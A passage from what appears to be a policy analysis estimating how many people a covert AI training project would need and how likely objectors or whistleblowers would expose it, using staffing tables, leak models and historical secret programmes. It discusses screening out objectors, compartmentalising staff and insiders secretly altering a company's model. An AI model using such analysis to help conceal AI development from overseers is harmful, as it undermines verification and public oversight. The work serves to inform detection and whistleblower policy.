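| Data | 1 / 4 / 12 | 0.5 / 3.5 / 18 | Judgement | About half |
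| Post-training | 2 / 3 / 4 | 1 / 3.2 / 6 | Lambert's estimate | Yes |
| Training software | 2 / 3 / 4 | 1 / 2.6 / 6 | Judgement | Yes |
| Evaluation | 1 / 2 / 3 | 0.5 / 1.8 / 4.5 | Judgement | Yes |
| Inference | 0 / 2 / 2 | 0 / 2.1 / 3 | Judgement | Yes |
| *Six technical functions together* | *8 / 18 / 30* | *4 / 17 / 45* | *Data, except the low figure* | |
| Hardware technicians | 1 / 1 / 2, all hours | 5 / 5 / 10 | Data | No |
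| Facility engineers | 1 / 1 / 2, all hours | 5 / 5 / 10 | Data | No |
| Guards | 0 / 1 / 2, all hours | 0 / 5 / 10 | Data | No |
| Computer security | 0 / 1 / 3 | 0 / 1 / 3 | Judgement | Yes |
| Management | 1 / 2 / 5 | 1 / 2 / 5 | Judgement | Yes |
| **Total** | | **15 / 35 / 83** | | **5 / 19 / 44** |

For the technical functions, the middle and high totals come from Arcee. Its thirteen daily staff and the 53 others credited by Sirovatka and colleagues amount to about 18 full-time staff if the 53 gave a tenth of their time, and roughly 30 if they gave a third. Arcee has not said how its thirteen divided the work, so the split between the rows is a guess even where the total is not. The low total adds Paino's five people for pre-training, Lambert's two for post-training and one evaluator. It assumes that these people also serve the finished model, are experienced and already have working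 software.

The people columns use three sets of assumptions about AI agents and back-up staff, all of them judgements. In the low estimate, agents take over two-thirds of the technical work and there are no spare people. In the middle estimate, they take over two-fifths of the work on data, training software and evaluation, and a fifth of the rest, with one spare person for every four technical posts. In the high estimate, agents take over none of the work and there is one spare person for every two technical posts. In the low and middle estimates, supervising the agents takes a quarter of the hours they replace.

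The middle assumption probably suits a project that runs an openly released model on its own chips. *DeepSeek-V4* reports a survey of 85 DeepSeek developers and researchers who used the model for coding every day. 52% said it was ready to be their main coding model, and another 39% leaned towards yes. They also complained that it made trivial mistakes and misread instructions, so people still have to spend a lot of time supervising it. A project that could rent the best closed models would do better.

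The last column separates witting staff from the rest. Engineers who repair the training software can't avoid knowing about the model, and would soon learn that its existence is a secret. Some data staff could clean text for months without asking what it was for. The half-and-half split is a guess, but it changes the middle estimate by less than two people. If the project hired people to write and grade examples, as DeepSeek did with 31 annotators for V3, they would add to the total but hardly at all to the number of witting staff.

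These figures exclude the people who use the model. Under the middle estimate of 19 staff, giving the model to 30 insiders would bring the number of people who knew about the project to 49.

### Cases A and C

The formula contributes little in Case A, because the lab's own employees fill almost every function. That leaves only the few people who make the alteration and those whose approval they need. The middle estimate of six is the same as in the earlier example of a lab with code review: two engineers, an evaluator, two reviewers and a manager. The low estimate, for a lab with weak controls, is the two engineers alone, and the high estimate is twelve people. All three are judgements, since nobody has published a documented case to count. The estimates include no reduction for AI, partly because this is the task an agent is most likely to refuse.

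Total staff in Case A is the number of people who built the host's model, so the longest contributor lists are the right ones to use. DeepSeek lists about 200 people for V3 and 320 for V4. At the high end, *Gemini 2.5* (2025) credits more than 3,000 people across Google, including operations staff.

For Case C, the middle estimate multiplies the Case B posts by ten, following Lambert's rule of thumb in Interconnects. OpenAI's history allows a rough check on that multiplier. The GPT-4 report credits 68 people with pre-training, including Paino, who later estimated that repeating the job would take five to ten people, a ratio of between 7 and 14. The comparison is loose, because many of the 68 worked on GPT-4 part time and the smaller team would have had better software, but ten is at least the right order of magnitude.

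The multiplication works better for some jobs than for others. If Lambert is right that the group making the final decisions can't grow, most of the 40 design posts in Case C would go to people running experiments for that group. Back-up cover falls to 1.1 because colleagues in a big team can stand in for one another. Agents take over only a fifth of the technical work. For site staff, the estimate uses the 550 people who support Microsoft's first Wisconsin building.

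| Function (middle estimates) | Case A | Case B | Case C | Credits for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and pre-training | – | 4 | 37 | 15 |
| Data | – | 4 | 37 | 36 |
| Post-training | 2 | 3 | 28 | 23 |
| Training software | – | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Evaluation | 1 | 2 | 19 | 14 |
| Inference | – | 2 | 19 | 21 |
| Computer security | – | 1 | 10 | – |
| Management and approval | 3 | 2 | 20 | – |
| Technicians, engineers and guards | host's staff | 15 | 550 | – |
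| **Total staff** | **320** | **35** | **750** | |
| **Witting staff** | **6** | **19** | **180** | |

The GPT-4 column uses the closest headings in OpenAI's list and counts only core contributors for post-training and evaluation. Its figures for data and inference are close to the Case C estimates. Its figures for design and training software are about half the Case C estimates or less, so the tenfold rule may give numbers that are too high there. But GPT-4 is more than three years old, and far more engineers worked on GPT-4.5.

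The range around the Case C figure is wide. The low estimate starts with the 85 people OpenAI marked as core contributors to GPT-4, as counted in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), with agents doing two-fifths of their work. It staffs the site at the lowest rate forecast for any of the big data centres. The high estimate starts with the 470 contributors to GPT-5 counted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which is close to the 465 technical staff named in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. It adds 70 people for security and management and the 800 staff Microsoft expects for two buildings.

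| | Low | Middle | High | How far it rests on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, total | 200 | 320 | 3,000 | Contributor lists |
| Case A, witting | 2 | 6 | 12 | Judgement only |
| Case B, total | 15 | 35 | 83 | Arcee and data-centre rotas |
| Case B, witting | 5 | 19 | 44 | Arcee, adjusted by judgement |
| Case C, total | 160 | 750 | 1,340 | Mostly one company's site |
| Case C, witting | 60 | 180 | 490 | A rule of thumb and contributor lists |

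The Case C totals leave out construction workers. Nearly 10,000 people worked on the Wisconsin site over two years, more than thirteen times the middle estimate of how many people would operate the project afterwards.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time in the middle estimate for Case B.

| Change | Total staff | Witting staff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 19 |
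| Frontier research: ten times the posts, same site | 219 | 187 |
| Half the time to finish | 53 to 88 | 34 to 66 |
| No help from AI agents | 41 | 23 |
| Agents take over two-thirds of the technical work | 29 | 13 |
| No back-up for technical staff | 32 | 16 |
| A new 10 MW site with its own power supply | over 145 | about 20 |

The headcount depends more on the project's intended distance from the frontier than on all the other inputs combined. An assessor who is unsure whether the project is meant to match last year's models or beat this year's can't give a useful estimate, however good the rest of the data is.

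Whether a project owns its data centre greatly affects how many people it involves, but barely changes how many know the secret. A project that rents chips or takes over its host's has about 20 people of its own, and the 15 site staff are still there but work for somebody else. If the project builds a data centre, construction rates from CSIS imply at least 110 person-years of work and more than 110 people, even for a small site.

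Spreading the chips over many small sites would not reduce the number of people needed. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that a small team can in principle train a model inside one secure facility, while an operation with hundreds or thousands of separate nodes needs many more people to install and run them. If each of 500 nodes needed a technician for one day a month, the work would take about 24 technicians, while five to ten could run one data centre of the same capacity.

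AI labour changes the middle estimate less than one might expect, because it reduces only the technical staff and supervision offsets a quarter of that saving. It would matter more if agents improved a great deal. Forethought imagines a few people directing a leading project that runs millions of superintelligent systems in parallel. In the formula, s would then rise to 1 and v would fall towards zero, leaving no technical staff. Case B would have 18 people, three of whom (the two managers and the security engineer) would know its purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly predicts that leaders, data-centre staff and whoever oversees the systems in use will remain after AI engineers are fully automated.

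### Fewer people for longer

The deadline has its own row in the table because people and time are partly interchangeable. Finishing in half the time takes twice the technical staff if pace rises in proportion to headcount, and four times as many if it rises only with the square root. A smaller team can also make up for its size by taking longer. Nine people doing the work of 18 would take twice as long in the first case but only about 1.4 times as long in the second, so a six-month project would take between about eight and a half months and a year.

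Extra staff can't shorten the main training run, because its length depends on the chips. A team also can't shrink below the few people it needs to check its AI agents' work.

Delay costs money if the project keeps its chips throughout. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, six more months with 2,048 chips would cost about $18 million. But delay also makes a fixed target easier to reach. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed every eight months, a project that starts a year later needs about a third as much to reach the same level. A project that wants to stay within six months of the frontier doesn't get this benefit, because the frontier advances in the meantime.

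A longer project also loses more people, and those who leave still know the secret. DeepSeek's lists suggest that roughly a tenth leave each year, since between 18 and 22 of V3's 150 technical names are missing from V4's list, sixteen months later. At that rate, counting replacements, a one-year project with 19 witting people would end with about 21 who know the secret, and a two-year project with ten would end with 12. Turnover at this rate therefore offsets only a little of the reduction from using a smaller team. A project under more strain might lose people faster.

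### Errors that spoil the estimate

Adding up credits by function counts some people several times. The seven pre-training lists in the GPT-4 report contain 125 credits but name only 68 people, two of whom appear on five lists. Adding the lists would therefore overstate the staff by 84%. Counting each of the 68 as full-time would also overstate the pre-training work, because some of them have credits under vision, post-training or evaluation too.

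Labels such as "core contributor" do not solve the problem, because companies use them differently. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* found that OpenAI marked 85 of GPT-4's 287 contributors as core, or 30%. Meta marked 42% for Llama 3, and Google marked 57% for the first Gemini models. Google's core group was eight times the size of OpenAI's, but it is hard to believe that Google needed eight times as many essential people.

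Leaving out suppliers makes a project look smaller than it is. OpenAI's 287 names do not include staff at Microsoft, which designed and managed the computers that GPT-4 trained on, and Arcee's thirteen do not include staff at its partners. A supplier's staff belong in the total if the project would stop without them, but in the witting count only if they know what they are supplying.

A third mistake is to treat a repeat run as a first run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. That does not show that a team of that size could have invented AlphaFold 2 in seven months. People who quote Paino's five to ten people as the staff needed for a frontier model make the same mistake, because those five to ten would inherit a working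 system.

Estimates also go wrong when they assign only one person to each key job. Even OpenAI had jobs like this. The GPT-4 report credits one person with the specialised chip code that let the model handle long texts. Written instructions can only partly replace that person. DeepSeek reports that two of its methods for stabilising V4's training were effective, but that it does not yet understand well why. If the engineer who had tuned them left halfway through a run, a replacement could follow the instructions but would have no theory to guide repairs if the methods stopped working. A project planned with no allowance for departures succeeds only if nobody resigns, and small teams are the most tempted to leave that allowance out.

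### Compared with teams of 13, 150 and 300

The estimates can be applied to three rough team sizes: 13 people, for Arcee's day-to-day team; 150, for the technical staff listed on DeepSeek-V3; and 300, for everyone listed on DeepSeek-V4.

Thirteen witting people would be more than enough for any version of Case A in the table. They could manage Case B if AI agents took on two-thirds of the technical work, or if the team were experienced and had no spare staff. They would still depend on 10 to 15 people to keep the chips running, whoever employed those people. Thirteen is well short of the lowest estimate for Case C, even though that estimate assumes a good deal of help from AI.

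A team of 150 is more than three times the highest witting figure for Case B, so a covert project of that size would either be badly overstaffed or be attempting something harder than catching up. It falls between the low and middle estimates for Case C. But DeepSeek's 150 people amounted to only about 70 full-time posts, on the earlier assumption that 31 of them worked on V3 full time and the rest gave it a third of their time. That is fewer than the 85 posts behind the lowest Case C estimate, which fits with V3 having come close to the frontier without passing it.

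A project with 300 witting staff would have two-thirds more than the middle estimate for Case C, and only a frontier project could use that many. Even 300 would not cover the total, because the middle estimate also includes 550 people to run the data centre. A project that could not borrow or rent a site of that size would have to find those people too.

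## How headcount sets the pressure to screen out objectors

How strictly a covert project would have to screen people depends on how many it tells about the work and how common objectors (people who would refuse, obstruct or report the work) are among those who could do it.

### The chance of at least one objector

Suppose a share p of qualified people would object on learning what the project is for. A recruit picked at random would not object with probability 1 − p. If the project picks N people independently, the chance that none of them would object is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. So:

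chance of at least one objector = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 13 people has a 1% chance (p) of objecting, the chance that nobody objects is 0.99^13, or 88%, which leaves a 12% chance of at least one objector. The table repeats this calculation for the three team sizes in the last section.

| Share who would object | 13 people | 150 people | 300 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 78% | 95% |
| 5% | 49% | 99.95% | over 99.99% |

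The middle estimates are 6, 19 and 180 witting people in Cases A, B and C. If each person independently has a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is 6%, 17% and 84%, respectively.

In the formula, p is the share of objectors in the group the project recruits from. To keep the chance of including at least one objector below 10%, p must be under 0.8% for a team of 13 (about one person in 125), 0.07% for 150 (one in 1,400) and 0.035% for 300 (one in 2,800). Doubling the team roughly halves this limit.

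The formula assumes that recruits' views are independent, which is rarely true. People who recruit their friends tend to get similar opinions, so the chance of having no objector is higher than the formula gives. If one member of such a group does object, however, several are likely to object together. The formula also treats objection as a fixed trait, but somebody who accepted the work in January may object in June because the purpose has changed or a colleague has spoken up.

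### How accurate the screening would have to be

If 200 of 1,000 candidates would object, and screening catches 97% of them without turning away anyone else, six objectors remain among 806 people. That is 0.74%, just inside the limit for a team of 13. For a team of 150, the limit is 0.07%, so even one objector among 801 remaining candidates (0.12%) would be too many.

In general, if q is the share of objectors before screening and p is the share the project can tolerate:

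share of objectors to catch = 1 − [p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [q ÷ (1 − q)]

| Share who would object before screening | 13 people | 150 people | 300 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 93% | 97% |
| 5% | 85% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| 20% | 97% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

No known test of people's intentions comes close to the figures in the bottom row. The CIA and the US National Security Agency (NSA) require all their personnel to take polygraph tests, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Candidates can hide their views, and many have never had to decide what they would do. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* raises the possibility of a company using AI systems to profile its employees and keep likely whistleblowers away from sensitive projects. The essay gives no evidence of how accurate this profiling would be, and even catching 95% of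 objectors would fall short of every figure in the bottom row.

A project with an unreliable test could turn away everyone who raised the slightest doubt, but it would lose some skill by doing so, which the next section estimates. It would also still have to approach people before hiring them. If a fifth of candidates would decline, filling 13 posts means approaching about 16 people, and the three who decline would learn at least that somebody is hiring for something unusual.

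### A model fitted to exposed secrets

The objector formula starts from an assumed share of objectors. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, started from real secrets that had come out. He wanted to test whether large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed hidden for as long as believers suppose. His formula for a group of constant size is:

chance of exposure within t years = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

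N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is each person's chance of exposing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The part in square brackets is the objector formula, which here gives the chance of at least one fatal leak in a year. The rest converts that yearly chance into the chance of a fatal leak over t years, assuming leaks arrive at random and at a steady rate.

To estimate p, Grimes took three American scandals and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each came out. The cases were PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance programme; the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated; and misleading forensic evidence from the FBI.

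| Secret | People counted | Years to exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.025% |

The lowest rate is one leak a year for every 245,000 people. At that rate, the chance of exposure stays at or below 5% for about 2,500 people keeping a secret for five years, about 1,250 for ten years, or about 500 for 25 years. Grimes meant these figures as a best case for the conspirators. They were enough for his purpose because he counted 411,000 people for the moon landing. These figures are far more reassuring for a covert AI project than the objector formula, since hundreds of people could apparently keep quiet for decades.

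Critics have attacked both the mathematics and the inputs. In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, Robbins (2017) pointed to a graph in which the chance of exposure fell as the conspirators died off, although a secret that is out cannot become secret again. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) fixed the formula for groups that change in size and noted that the results for groups of constant size stood. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) used the corrected formula with the same lowest leak rate.

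The formula for constant groups still has another fault. The part in square brackets can never exceed 1, so the formula gives at most one expected leak a year even for a million conspirators, and their chance of exposure would take three years to reach 95%. This makes almost no difference for a few hundred people.

The inputs are a bigger problem. For PRISM, Grimes counted the entire staff of the NSA as conspirators, but Robbins thinks the true number could have been hundreds or even tens. Grimes acknowledged that his figure was probably far too high. He chose it deliberately, because a larger group lowers the estimated chance that any one member leaks. On the other hand, Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that nobody can count the secrets that are still safe, so using only exposed ones may make people seem more likely to leak than they are. Grimes conceded this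 too, but judged that his other choices more than made up for it.

Hagen also doubts that the three cases belong together. The Tuskegee researchers published in medical journals, so their work was hardly secret from their profession. He discusses the philosopher M Dentith's objection that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. Edward Snowden, who exposed PRISM, was a contractor who found out about it, and the other two were employees who discovered or objected to what colleagues were doing. Hagen accepts that they were at least insiders in their institutions. But he argues that the number of people in a position to find out has little to do with an institution's size, and that nobody knows how to measure that number.

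### Why the two models disagree

The table compares the two models for the same three teams, using five years for Grimes's model. The last row recalculates the PRISM leak rate assuming that 300 people knew about the programme instead of 30,000.

| Model | 13 people | 150 people | 300 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one objector, if 1% would object | 12% | 78% | 95% |
| Exposure, lowest rate in Grimes | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
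| Exposure, FBI rate in Grimes | 1.6% | 17% | 30% |
| Exposure, PRISM rate if 300 people knew | 2.6% | 26% | 44% |

Most of the gap comes from whom Grimes counted as knowing about PRISM. If only 300 people knew, each was a hundred times more likely to leak than his lowest rate implies, and the chance that a team of 150 is exposed rises from 0.3% to 26%.

Most of the remaining gap is there because the models measure different events. An objector may refuse, resign or work slowly without telling anyone outside the project. If 1% of staff would object and one objector in five would expose the project within five years, the objector formula gives 26% for 150 people, the same as the recalculated PRISM rate. The one-in-five figure is an assumption, but it shows that the two models are compatible.

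Another difference is that Grimes's leak rates describe people an employer had already selected. NSA staff had chosen a career in secret work and passed a security check, so many potential objectors had left or never joined. The right comparison for his rates is therefore the share of objectors who remain after screening, not the 20% who might object beforehand.

A covert AI project would also be shorter and smaller than the conspiracies Grimes had in mind. Ross shows in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments of this kind cannot rule out a small conspiracy that doesn't need to add members. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their aim. A team of 13 that needed ten months to finish would need secrecy only for those ten months.

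### Three secret programmes

The Manhattan Project is the best-documented case. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used a once-secret personnel report that put its staff at 125,310 at its 1944 peak. Allowing for turnover, he estimated that about 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945. The historian Alexandra Levy explains in Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* that most of them did not know the goal was a new type of bomb. Life magazine estimated in 1945 that a few dozen men knew the project's full meaning and perhaps a thousand others knew it involved atoms. Those figures are probably too low, because the scientists at Los Alamos generally knew they were building a bomb, but the people who knew were certainly a tiny part of the total.

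At the lowest exposure rate in Grimes's model, 125,310 people would have a 70% chance of exposing a secret within three years, while 1,000 would have a chance of about 1%. The Manhattan Project stayed out of the newspapers until August 1945, but its official history records more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorised people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). That is about one for every 320 people who worked there. Most seem to have been accidental. Investigators once traced a series of sermons about uranium-235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

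Open moral objection was much rarer. Holdren's *Retrospective* describes the physicist Joseph Rotblat as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds, though Physics Today's *Joseph Rotblat* says "perhaps the only scientist". Rotblat had joined because he feared a German bomb, and he asked to leave at the end of 1944, once it was clear that Germany would not build one. The project let him return to Liverpool, and he did not expose it. One person among the one or two thousand who knew is 0.05% to 0.1%, close to the share that a team of 150 could tolerate.

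Besides Rotblat, the count should include at least three people at Los Alamos who passed secrets to the Soviet Union, Klaus Fuchs, David Greenglass and Theodore Hall. Hall later explained that he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb, so he was an objector as well as a spy. Wellerstein's figures suggest that Los Alamos and its related sites employed a couple of thousand people at most, so about 0.15% of them told a foreign government. Spread over two and a half years, that is roughly 150 times Grimes's lowest yearly rate. Vetting did not stop them, although investigators checked some 400,000 potential employees early in the project.

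South Africa's bomb programme was closer in size to a covert AI project. Published accounts put its staff at about 1,000 over its life and no more than about 300 at any one time. It ran from the 1970s until 1989 and produced six finished bombs. No member of staff is known to have gone public before President F. W. de Klerk announced the programme in 1993, after the country had dismantled the weapons. For 300 people over 15 years, Grimes's lowest rate gives a 2% chance of exposure and his FBI rate gives 66%. The lack of a known whistleblower fits the lower rate better, although one case cannot settle which rate is right. But other governments did not need a whistleblower to detect the programme. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed the test site in the Kalahari Desert, and several governments pressed South Africa to abandon a test there.

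PRISM, the most recent of the three, stayed secret for about six years, until Snowden disclosed it in 2013. Nobody has published the number of people who knew about it, so we can't calculate what share of them he represented. He was not on the programme's staff, and the objector formula would have missed him if N had included only the people the NSA had chosen to tell. A covert AI project would also have people outside its staff who could find out about it, such as the administrators who can read its files and the engineers who allocate its chips.

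| Programme | Staff | People who knew the purpose | Objectors and leaks | How the secret ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 125,000 at peak, about 485,000 in total | Perhaps one or two thousand | One scientist left, at least three spied, over 1,500 cases of leaked information | Public announcement after three years |
| South Africa's bomb | Up to 300 at once, about 1,000 in total | Not published | No public leak by staff | Satellite image in 1977, announcement in 1993 |
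| PRISM | 30,000 at the whole NSA | Not published, perhaps hundreds or fewer | One contractor | Public leak after about six years |

All three were state programmes whose staff could believe they were defending their country. According to the official history, as described by the Federation of American Scientists, the main grounds for keeping the Manhattan Project's secrets were patriotism and loyalty to the men who were fighting, more than fear of punishment. A state's covert AI project could perhaps rely on the same motives. Insiders secretly altering a company's model for their own benefit could not, so more people would probably object in Case A than the record of these programmes suggests.

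### How many people would object

Nobody has measured the share of AI researchers who would object to a covert project, and the nearest evidence varies widely with what people had to do. Giving an opinion is the easiest way to object. In July 1945 the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago polled 150 of its scientists on how to use the bomb, and 19 of them (13%) chose options that ruled out military use. Objections also depend on the aim of the work. When Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019, they found overwhelming opposition to work on lethal autonomous weapons and much less to work on military logistics.

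Signing a letter is riskier, because an employer can read the names. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. They were just under 4% of the roughly 85,000 staff at Google's parent company. Many of the rest may never have seen the letter, so 4% is a low estimate of the share who agreed with it. About a dozen people reportedly resigned, or roughly 0.014% of the staff.

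With these two figures, the objector formula puts the chance that a group of 150 people includes at least one who would sign at over 99%, and the chance that it includes at least one who would resign at about 2%. An assessor who uses signatures to estimate p will therefore overstate how many people would take a personal risk. But the resignation figure may be too low for a covert project, because Google's staff could protest openly instead of resigning, and their protest led the company not to renew the contract.

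Staff letters also show how much employees' views depend on those of their colleagues. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board that had dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, resigned. The letter was not about the purpose of the work, and many people probably signed because their colleagues had, so the signatures should not be counted as independent decisions.

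Scher gives the only estimate that directly concerns frontier AI research. He guesses informally that if an international agreement made some of this research a crime, total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and thinks it depends on how credible the enforcement is.

This does not mean that p is 90% to 99%, because effort includes money and chips as well as people, and Scher expects investors to withdraw. Many researchers would stop because they feared prison or their colleagues' disapproval, and most of them would just find other work. Someone who declines in advance deprives the project of their skill but cannot expose it from within, because they never join the staff.

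Recruiting would still be dangerous if most researchers were reluctant. If only one in ten was willing, filling 13 posts would mean approaching about 130 people, and if one in a hundred was willing, about 1,300. Each person who declined would have reason to suspect a crime and, under an agreement that rewarded reports, to report it. After a ban, the risk of exposure could therefore depend more on how many people were approached than on how many were hired.

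This evidence supports a wide range for p. The starting share of 20% is a little higher than the Chicago poll and well below opposition to autonomous weapons. It seems reasonable for a project that breaks the law or deceives the public. For a state's catch-up training run, which many engineers would see as ordinary national policy, 1% to 5% is easier to defend. The share who would expose the project is certainly smaller, and the Los Alamos spies and the Maven resignations suggest that it could be 0.1% or less.

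### Telling staff less

The Manhattan Project's military director, General Leslie Groves, wanted each person to know what their job required and nothing more. This reduces N in the objector formula. If only 50 of a project's 300 people knew its purpose, and each of them had a 1% chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objector would be 39%, compared with 95% if all 300 knew.

The calculation leaves out unwitting staff, who can work out the project's purpose for themselves. Because the project never screened them for their views on it, objectors are as common among them as in the general talent pool. Suppose a project has 13 witting staff, screened so that there is only a 10% chance that at least one objects. It also has 20 unwitting staff, each with a 10% chance of discovering the purpose and a 20% chance of objecting if they do. Each unwitting person then has a 2% chance of becoming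 an objector, and the overall chance of at least one objector is 1 − 0.9 × 0.98^20, or 40%. The unwitting staff account for about three-quarters of that risk.

Dividing the work to keep people from seeing the whole project also makes the research harder. Many Manhattan Project scientists protested that they could not do science under Groves's compartmentalisation rule, and a model's core team would have the same problem, since its members need to know what the others are finding. Groves could hide the project's purpose from tens of thousands of plant operators because their job was to watch dials. A training run has few jobs like that outside the data centre.

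Separating teams may do more to weaken warnings than to prevent them, because an employee who has seen only part of the project has less evidence to show. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that a company could isolate its teams so that few employees understood the whole project, while AI assistants passed information between teams to limit the loss of productivity. If that worked, it would remove part of the technical drawback that Groves's scientists complained about. It would also put much of the knowledge in the assistants' records, where an auditor with access could find it.

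### Making it easier to report

Whether an objector reports depends partly on what they would lose by doing so. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* uses the philosopher Charles Pigden's term "defectible" for a conspiracy whose members would lose little and gain a lot by leaving and exposing it. Snowden exposed PRISM even though he was likely to lose a lot. Whistleblower schemes try to make such sacrifices unnecessary, for example by protecting people who come forward or paying them.

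Scher points to the whistleblower scheme run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The scheme lets people report anonymously, protects them from retaliation and gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties collected. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families if their countries might punish them.

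The objector formula gives a rough estimate of what such a scheme could add. Suppose 5% of the staff who know the secret would object, and a scheme raised the share of objectors who report from one in ten to one in two.

| Witting staff | One objector in ten reports | One objector in two reports |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 14% |
| 13 | 6% | 28% |
| 150 | 53% | 98% |

For a project of 150 people, the whistleblower programme would raise the chance of a report from 50% to near certainty. For six insiders altering a company's model, it would still miss about six cases in seven. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes such programmes as simple and ready to use, but says their effectiveness is unclear because it depends so much on the number and loyalty of accomplices. They would work best against large projects, and governments would need other methods, such as code review inside companies,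 against small ones.

Other measures do not depend on an objector coming forward. Scher suggests that inspectors interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows them to do with staff at chemical plants. He also suggests that high-risk organisations regularly provide signed statements from at least five employees in different divisions that no banned research is under way. An employee who knew of such research would have to lie in writing to sign, but five who knew nothing could sign honestly. It would help if inspectors chose the signatories from the people who work most closely with the chips and the training code.

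National leaders can also remove the excuse of only following orders. In 1973 CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter. Scher proposes that leaders declare secret frontier research a serious offence even when a superior has ordered it.

A report exposes a project only if somebody believes it. Hagen gives several examples of apparent confessions that never got a suspected conspiracy accepted as fact. In AI the problem may be worse, because claims of astonishing progress are common. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that the public might dismiss an employee's warning that a secret model is speeding up research as more hype. A commenter on the essay thought a whistleblower would need proof, such as the model's own research output, logs of it working unaided or a large volume of internal correspondence.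 A regulator that could inspect the company's computers would need much less evidence, since a credible account of where to look might justify a visit.

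## How much expertise the screening would cost

A crude screening test turns away many people who would have joined. If a fifth of candidates would object, and a project rejects half of all candidates to be sure of catching them, it also loses three in eight of the people who would not have objected. How much this harms the project depends on how many people have the skills, how many the project needs, and whether the people it rejects are better or worse at the work than the ones it keeps.

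### How many people could do the work

The talent pool is everyone with the skills a project needs, whether or not they would join. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, estimated the pool at about 5,000 people, the technical staff of the top AI companies. The names credited on six models (GPT-5, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2) added up to 2,708, and MIRI nearly doubled that total to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that publish too little for their staff to be counted.

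Some of those lists have since grown. If the roughly 3,000 names on Gemini 2.5 and the 591 on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash replace the older lists, the same six developers alone have about 5,000 names. But the longer lists include operations and business staff, so 5,000 is still a reasonable estimate of how many people have technical experience at a leading lab.

MIRI thinks a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. It bases this on what people in the field commonly believe and on one remark by David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute" to develop a frontier model. Luan can only trust people whose work he knows, and he was presumably thinking of people who could lead development, so the number who could contribute must be larger.

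The wider counts are in the tens of thousands, the figure Scher prefers for researchers relevant to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, but most have probably never worked on a large training run, so these are mainly people who could learn the job.

There are also capable people whom nobody thinks of as AI researchers. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) examined 403 consultancies that offer machine-learning services and employ about 3.27 million people. Using LinkedIn profiles, they estimated that about 1,100 of these employees had strong machine-learning research skills, with an 80% confidence interval from 252 to 3,165. The interval is wide because their best classifier wrongly accepted about 7% of unqualified people, or some 240,000 across the whole workforce, so the estimate depends heavily on their assumptions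 about how rare the skill is. With the same method, they estimated that Anthropic had nine research staff out of 2,000, which they acknowledge is implausible.

A practical test supports the claim that the talent exists. Schons and colleagues gave eight organisations, some of them not on their list of consultancies, three days to implement a method for removing selected knowledge from a model. Three scored above 90%, two earned a conditional recommendation and three failed.

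Ma (2025), in *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*, quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that companies were betting on a "medium-sized handful of people" to find the remaining ideas needed for superintelligence. In the same interview, he said that tens or hundreds of thousands of people could probably do this kind of work. Meta was trying to hire his staff at the time, reportedly with signing bonuses of $100 million, so he had a reason to play down the value of a few top researchers. The two statements are still compatible, because finding a new idea is a different job from carrying it out.

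### Skill lost when half the pool is gone

Suppose skill in the pool follows a bell curve. The natural unit is the standard deviation, a measure of spread: about one person in 44 is more than two standard deviations above the average. If a project hires the best fraction f of the pool, then:

average skill of the team = φ(z) ÷ f

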